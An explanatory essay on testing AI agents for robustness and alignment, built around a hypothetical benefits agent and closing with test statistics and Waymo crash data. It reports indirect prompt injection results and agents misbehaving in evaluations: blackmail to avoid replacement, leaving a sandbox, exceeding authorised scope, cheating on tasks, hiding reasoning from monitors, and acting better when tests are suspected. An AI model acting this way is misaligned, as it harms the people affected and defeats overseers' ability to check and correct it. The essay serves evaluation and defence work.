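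Suppose the hypothetical benefits agent decides 99.9% of 10,000 sampled files correctly, but continues the payment whenever a letter contains one particular sentence. No honest claimant would write that sentence, so it is not in the sample. If claimants may write whatever they like, the worst case is that the agent pays every fraudulent claim. Even during an attack, average accuracy would barely change. If 50 fraudulent claimants in 10,000 used the sentence, accuracy would fall only to about 99.4%.

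The flaw matters only if someone has a motive to plant the sentence and a way to get it in front of the agent, as a fraudster does. If the sentence caused a suspension instead, no claimant would want to write it, but a landlord who wanted a tenant out could put it in the tenancy agreement. Before choosing T, the tester therefore needs a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can change.

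A search can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it finds, but not that nothing worse exists. Mądry and colleagues note that, for images, we can never be certain that an attack has found the most damaging example.

### Red teams, automated search and hidden instructions

Security experts and armies have long used red teams. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as a group of security experts or members of an organisation who deliberately attack the organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A "blue team" may respond to the attacks.

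A program can also search for the worst case. It proposes a change, scores the agent's response, and uses the score to choose the next change. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the program is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI says it built the program because existing red-teaming methods don't scale and its latest models already score close to the maximum on common robustness tests.

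Agents are exposed to prompt injection, a kind of attack that hardly affected earlier software. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads while working, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from an attack typed straight into the chat. As in a matched perturbation test, the tester runs an ordinary task with and without a planted instruction and checks whether the agent carried the instruction out. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, made this a standard test by planting instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The hypothetical benefits agent would need such a test more than most agents because it reads letters from strangers all day.

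### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest early test of this kind on agents, a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break stated policies in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

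Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. An office that tested its agent only through chat would have missed most of this vulnerability.

The average attack success rate over all sessions was 12.7%, but every model eventually failed on every kind of violation the organisers targeted. Zou and colleagues also ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per target, the models broke policy on 20% to 60% of targets, and with ten, most models came close to 100%. These rates show that attacks transfer easily between models, but not how often a new attacker would succeed, because each attack had already worked on some model. Larger and more capable models were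 not consistently harder to break.

A second competition focused on indirect injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Current agents

The best models have improved a good deal since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), its report on testing the model, gives results on a fixed set of 1,130 attacks derived from the second competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic no longer reports results on the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the best possible score for several releases.

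Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with repeated attacks on each scenario. The following results are for the model with extended reasoning switched on. The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the agent reads and, in the browser test, also what it tries to do:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
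|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and in computer use, but attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The share of scenarios broken is closer to the worst case, because a persistent attacker needs only one success. The rate per attempt better indicates what a single opportunistic attack would achieve.

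Even the coding figures may be too low. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an attacking program that had been trained on these 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. A program trained against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded in more of them.

Outside the laboratories, the security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker of AI hazards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. An office that chose its model on price or general ability could easily end up with one near the most vulnerable end of that range.

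These sources are less independent than they look. Gray Swan ran both competitions, helped build the set of 1,130 attacks, supplied the attacking program for two of the three settings in the table, and runs the tracker. If its methods miss a type of weakness, most of these figures won't reflect it.

### Certified robustness

For some systems, a mathematical guarantee can replace the search. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for an image classifier:

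1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most common answer. This procedure is the "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to it and not to the original.

Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least p₁ under this noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most p₂. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance R of the one tested:

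R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.10, R is about 0.64. Changing the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the majority can't change until the image has moved at least a distance R.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values to shift by about 0.03 each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier classified 67% of the images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified distance of at least 0.5. At a distance of 3, the best figure was 12%. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the probabilities are estimated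 from a sample.

Within that distance, no attacker can change the answer, whatever their skill or budget. This is a much stronger claim than any red team can support. But it applies to only one image at a time, and the unchanged answer may still be wrong.

The guarantee does not carry over to the benefits agent's letters, because the distance between two texts doesn't measure how much their meanings differ, as the Welsh translation and the deleted "not" showed. A tester could add noise to the numbers that a model turns words into, but a certified region wide enough to contain the translation would probably also contain the letter without "not", and the agent would then have to give both letters the same decision. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that certifies regions of other shapes, along with negative results for the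 method. Another shape would help only if its boundary followed meaning. The planted sentence isn't a small change by any of these measures, since an attacker can add as much text as the letter has room for.

Certificates are also harder to apply to an agent that acts in several steps, because each certificate covers only one input. A small change to the input at the first step can lead the agent to a different file at the second. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the classifier, so a tester could in principle treat a whole run, from the first input to the final decision, as one classification. This could require 100,000 complete runs for a single claimant, and it would cover only changes to the first input, not an instruction in a document that the agent opens halfway through.

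The office can still get a limited guarantee for a short list of changes by testing every combination. Twenty irrelevant edits, each either made or not made, give 1,048,576 versions of a file, a large but finite number. This method doesn't work for the free text of a letter, because the possible changes can't all be listed.

### From "no attack found" to "robust"

For most agents, then, the evidence against attack is a search that failed. To conclude from it that real attackers will fail too, the office needs four premises:

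1. The search was competent, so it would probably have found an attack if there was one.
2. The testers put in at least as much effort as real attackers will.
3. The allowed set included everything that real attackers can change.
4. The system in use is the one that the testers attacked.

Each premise can fail independently, and a specific reason to think one has failed is called a defeater. All four premises concern outsiders who mislead the agent. Alignment evaluation covers whether the agent itself pursues something other than its task.

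*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against relying on competence and effort. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

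Three of the defences show how misleading a fixed test can be. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rearrange or mark the text given to the model, and 2% of the time against a third that trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive search raised all three rates to 95% or more. The defences were fitted to the standard attacks, either through training or by their designers.

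Automated search also missed vulnerabilities that people found. On a selected subset of cases, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively broke every case. An office could therefore run a sophisticated program, find nothing, and still be vulnerable. The comparison is between one program and many people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker. For images, it is easier to tell whether a search is competent. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that it wasn't missing much. Nasr and colleagues consider the corresponding methods for text still unreliable.

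Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is right about proof, but an office doesn't need proof against every conceivable attacker, and a failed search is still evidence about attackers with less skill, money and access than the testers had. If professionals with full knowledge of the benefits agent spend a month trying to break it and fail, an aggrieved claimant working alone for an afternoon probably won't succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results don't show what resources an attacker would need.

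In a related argument about its own tests, Anthropic says that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument holds for an attacker who has to practise on the live system. But if the model is publicly available, anyone can practise on a private copy, and the 2025 competition showed that attacks often transfer.

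The argument from effort is also weaker when there are many attackers. Suppose each attempt on the benefits agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a sentence that works. A red team that makes 200 attempts has about a 96% chance of finding nothing. If 10,000 claimants try once each, they will find about two such sentences on average, and the finders can post them online for others to use without any skill. So the office should compare its testers with everyone who might attack, including people who share what they find, and should record how many attempts the testers made, how long they took and what they knew about the agent.

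The choice of allowed set can reverse the result. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Testers who had looked only at coding would have found no successful attack. The benefits office could make the same mistake by planting instructions in letters but never in scanned tenancy agreements or the notes field of the payroll database. Attacks may also arrive through other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, includes testing several agents together among its research priorities.

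Test results for one model may not apply to its replacement, even when both come from the same supplier. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. In the coding test, the rates were similar, at 0.31% and 0.45%. An office that switched from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 and repeated only the coding test would not learn that attempts to hijack its agent through a web page had become about 30 times more likely to succeed.

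## Alignment evaluation: testing whether an agent acts as intended

The tests described so far cover failures caused by an accident or an attacker while an agent is trying to do its task. An agent can also fail because it pursues something else. Alignment evaluation tests whether an agent pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it has a reason not to.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical benefits agent rewarded it during training for every case it closed. It has learned that cases close fastest when it asks for documents and sets the shortest deadline the rules allow, because many claimants miss the deadline and their claims lapse. Each request is within the rules, so the caseworkers who mark the tests accept it. The agent also treats all surnames alike, reacts correctly to undeclared wages, and accurately predicts which of its decisions the caseworkers will accept.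 It is stable, skilled and calibrated, but it works towards an outcome nobody at the office wants.

An alignment evaluation takes the intentions of developers and users as given. If the office did want claims to lapse, this agent would pass. Giving models moral dilemmas tests something different.

### Giving the agent a reason to break a rule

One test design gives the agent a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule. The benefits office could tell its agent to clear 50 cases by evening, forbid it to suspend a payment without an identity check, and then take the identity-check service offline. A well-aligned agent would report that it can't finish, but another might record checks it never made.

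One such run can't show why the agent broke the rule, because the agent may have misread an error message as a completed check. Testers therefore run a matched perturbation test, comparing the original scenario with a variant that removes the supposed motive, in this case the target of 50 cases. If the agent records false checks in 12 of 100 runs with the target and in 1 of 100 without it, the target explains most of them. If the numbers are 12 and 11, testers should look for a misunderstanding instead.

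The best-known study with this design is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, although its models are now several generations old. The researchers gave 16 models control of e-mail at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and came across private information it could use against him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Other variants kept only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Either could be enough to produce harmful conduct, which almost disappeared when the researchers removed both.

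Anthropic, which published the study, concluded that the behavior arose "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The variants are evidence against confusion, because a confused model should have made the same mistake even without a motive. The evidence for deliberate strategy is weaker, since it comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the decision. The researchers also left the model almost no harmless way to protect its goal, so the 96% rate does not estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

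Newer tests use more ordinary conflicts. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. This is a steep decline within one developer's models. We can't compare these rates with the blackmail rates, because taking a file is a much milder act.

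An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would score 0% on such a test. As with invariance, the test needs to be paired with difficult tasks that the agent can finish without breaking any rule.

### Audits by another model

People can write only so many scenarios by hand. Anthropic has published two programs, Petri and Bloom, that use other models for much of this work. With Petri, the tester describes a situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates the results of the agent's tools, and adapts its approach over many turns. A "judge" model then reads the whole exchange and scores it for signs of deception, excessive flattery and other faults. Bloom starts from a description of one behavior, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often the behavior occurs.

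Petri is more useful for finding problems the tester hasn't thought of, and Bloom for measuring known problems. The benefits office could use Petri to look for any way its agent misleads caseworkers. If it found that the agent records checks it hasn't made, the office could use Bloom to measure how often this happens across hundreds of invented files.

The quality of the auditor and the judge depends on the models that run them. An auditor may invent a payroll database that no real office would have, and the agent may detect that it is unrealistic. A judge from the same model family as the agent may miss the same problems the agent misses, so someone should check a sample of its scores by hand.

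### Unsanctioned actions during a British test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge when its security team noticed data leaving one of its systems. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

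Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. We can't infer from these counts how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

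AISI accidentally created a conflict between goal and rule in some runs, where an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. But the agent acted the same way in some runs without the error, so the apparent impossibility can't be the full explanation.

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. The incident is arguably a better test of alignment than it would have been with an explicit ban. An employer doesn't expect to list every kind of fraud that an employee must not commit.

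### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AISI later ran simulated cybersecurity scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra attacked even though its instructions prohibited attacks on any unlisted target. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway.

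OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's new suite of alignment evaluations includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent.

Both could be right, because OpenAI's simulation draws on everyday work, while AISI chose situations that resembled recent incidents and left out OpenAI's standard safeguards. An agent can improve on average and still get worse in the rare situations that matter most. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as inclination, and a weaker model might try just as often but fail. The benefits office would need both kinds of test and should count attempts separately from successes.

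OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after its own alignment tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) writes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, didn't always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back.

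GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before a task was complete. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says it is difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The benefits office would face the same problem. Its agent would be useless if it stopped whenever a payslip was missing, but if it never stopped, it might look for the claimant's wages in places it has no right to search. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour.

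### How cheating distorts measures of ability

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, measures ability by a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

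| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

The same problem can affect any success rate, including those from robustness tests. If the benefits agent clears its caseload by recording checks it never made, a test based only on the final status of each case will count this as success.

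METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's faults, including the cheating, and thought OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. If future models show far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound, because the reported rate of misbehavior depends on how much of it the monitors catch. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs and the monitors catch 80% of these, so they report a rate of 8%. If the agent gets better at hiding and they catch only 20%, the reported rate falls to 2% even though the agent misbehaves as often as before.

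To interpret a fall, an outsider therefore needs to know whether training could have taught the model to hide bad intentions. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company doesn't train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. METR notes that traditional pre-release testing can't settle whether training could have taught a model to hide, because this requires deep access to the developer's systems. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

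### Evaluation awareness as a failure of invariance

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. If signs of a test change an agent's decisions, those decisions lack invariance. A tester could check the benefits agent for this by changing a claimant's name from "Test Person 7" to "Ms Clarke". Whether a file is part of a test has no bearing on entitlement, so this is one of the least disputable members of the set I.

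In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes how often it cheats. The test compared two versions of a task with a tempting shortcut. They were identical except that one began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

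The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have hinted that conduct mattered, which would affect even a model that had not identified the task as a test. Both versions were tests, so the experiment compared a test with a more obvious test, not with real use. Even so, it is worrying that Fable 5.2 fails a check that 5.1 roughly passes. In an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, 5.2 still exploited the flaws.

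Evaluation awareness can grow without anyone training for it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI reported on a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve a model's abilities and included no safety training. During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a small training run meant to reduce deception, in which awareness rose even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Hobbhahn expects the same for everyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning.

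Models don't always write down such a suspicion, so Anthropic also looks for it in their internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the suspicion seems to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes the figures in the right-hand column from the system card for Mythos 5.2:

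| Model | Scenarios in which it used something outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts with an awareness score of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 20.6%, which came from written reasoning. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing and objects that it gives little idea of how, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

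In the table, Opus 5.5 used things outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, although their awareness scores were almost the same. A general rise in awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the scores come from different scenarios, and Opus 5.5 might be better at recognising sandbox tests in particular.

Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal activity. Anthropic suppressed the patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, then repeated its audits. It reported modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look slightly better behaved than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may help the model recognise attempts to misuse it, in which case the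 suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use.

Believing that it is being tested can also make an agent behave worse. An agent that mistakes a live system for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI doesn't know to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise when they deceived real people. The benefits agent could make the same mistake with a real claimant whose file looked artificial.

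### From good conduct in tests to good conduct in use

Suppose the invented agent behaves well in every alignment evaluation. To conclude that it will behave well with real claimants, the office has to assume that the tests included the situations in which it would misbehave, that it acts the same when it suspects a test, that the testers would have noticed any misconduct, and that nothing important changes once it is in use.

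The incident at AISI shows how hard it is to test the right situations, since the conduct went beyond what experienced testers had anticipated. Developers respond by running more tests and making them more realistic, as with OpenAI's simulation based on real coding work. The benefits office could similarly build scenarios from old files. But a scenario drawn from past work can't include a temptation that has never arisen, such as access to a new payment tool.

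A stronger objection is that an agent may behave well only in tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares such agents to disloyal employees who pass every security check, and concludes that no evaluation before release can detect them. This conclusion follows from the survey's definition of such an agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Whether a real agent could avoid detection depends on how reliably it recognises tests.

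Let a be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and m the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not suspect a test. If it always behaves well when it does, then:

observed rate of misconduct = (1 − a) × m

Suppose m is 5%. If the agent recognises 90% of tests, the office observes misconduct in 0.5% of them, a tenth of the rate it should expect in use if live files never look like tests. If the agent recognises 99%, the observed rate falls to 0.05%, but 10,000 tests would still produce about five incidents. Only an agent that recognises every test would show no misconduct. Running many tests therefore helps, provided that the office investigates the five incidents and doesn't dismiss them as negligible.

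Developers also try to reduce *a*. Ivanov says he has built alignment tests, called LURE, that models can't distinguish from production data (records of real use). He would accept models that suspect a test during real use too, as long as they can't tell the two apart. That seems right for predicting conduct, although an agent that took live files for fiction could be dangerous for the reason given above. Anthropic tries to make *a* matter less. In its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

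Even a realistic test fails if the testers miss the misconduct. peralice at first thought the grading program had wrongly flagged several runs of Fable 5.2, because the model's description of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the description didn't match the code. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

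Developers study a model's internal activity as well as its text. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 internally represented some reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Such signals could eventually alert a monitor even if the model wrote nothing suspicious. For now, researchers have to work out what each pattern means before a monitor can flag it.

Conditions also change after release. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The assessment is still "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic relies on behavioural tests, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research (the study of internal activity). Mowshowitz tentatively agrees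 with the assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he worries that Anthropic argues only from what has changed since the last model, because a series of small changes, each easy to dismiss, could add up to a large one.

Monitoring an agent in use has an advantage over every test before release, because it observes the agent's actual conduct and requires no assumption about how the agent behaves elsewhere. However, it may still detect a problem too late. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. In the benefits office, a monitor would have to act before the next payment run. For example, it could hold every suspension for which the identity-check service has no record of a check, regardless of what the agent wrote in the file.

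## How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agent has decided 1,000 test files without wrongly suspending a payment. Its failure rate might be zero, but an agent that wrongly suspends an average of one payment per 1,000 files would have about a 37% chance of the same result, so the clean record can't rule that rate out.

Let p be the probability of a wrongful suspension on one file. If the files are independent, the probability of n files without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

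(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean files, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were above 0.3%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%.

To support a claim of fewer than 1 wrongful suspension in 10,000 decisions, the office needs about 30,000 clean trials. With one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials in total, and with two, about 63,000. It has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

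The test can also fail agents that meet the target. An agent that wrongly suspends 1 payment in 20,000 has half the target error rate, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For an agent that wrongly suspends 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Caseworkers checking the test results need to review only the cases where the agent suspended a payment, because a wrongful suspension can't occur anywhere else. If the agent suspends 2% of 30,000 payments, they have 600 files to review. They also have to recognise the wrongful suspensions among them. If they miss half, the true limit on the rate of wrongful suspensions is twice the calculated one.

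### Many versions of the same case

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the matched tests in this field reuse cases. The ChatGPT Health study, for example, collected 960 answers from 16 variants of each of 60 cases. If an agent handles one variant of a case correctly, it will probably handle the other 15 correctly too, so those 15 add little evidence.

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With m variants per case and a correlation of ρ between the results for variants of the same case, the usual formula is:

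effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose an agent gave acceptable answers to all 16 variants of each of 60 cases, 960 answers in total, and the correlation between answers to the same case was 0.5. The effective sample is 960/(1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 113, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/113, about 2.7%. If the answers were independent, it would be 3/960, about 0.3%. Adding more variants would hardly help, because at this correlation 60 cases are equivalent to at most 120 independent trials, however many variants each has.

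The same arithmetic can greatly weaken the benefits office's claim. If its 30,000 trials are 30 variants of each of 1,000 files, and the correlation is again 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 1,900 independent trials. The office could then claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 650, rather than 1 in 10,000.

A clean record has no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so the office has to assume a value or estimate it from another agent that did fail. The formula is also only approximate here, because it describes the precision of an average. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model of clustered failures, gives a limit of about 1.5% for the 60 cases at the same correlation. If the variants of each case always passed or failed together, the limit would be about 5%.

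Clustering can also create the appearance of progress. Pan and colleagues analysed 224 occasions when Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected for independent events, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

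### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, even 1 failure in 10,000 is far too many. Aviation engineers have long aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing cannot support claims of ultrahigh dependability before a system goes into use. It shows that someone whose only evidence is that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year of operation without failure is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years.

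The benefits office could try to reduce the testing it needs by having a second agent check every suspension, but this works only if the two agents' errors are independent. If they are, and each agent approves one wrongful suspension in 1,000, both will approve only one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that engineers can't assume such independence, and that establishing it by experiment would take as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. The objection is especially strong for AI agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

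In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

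### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo has now driven almost that distance by carrying paying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
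| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, because with 3 observed crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number only goes up to about 9.

This is the company's own analysis, but an independent one reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the sort people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where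 the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.
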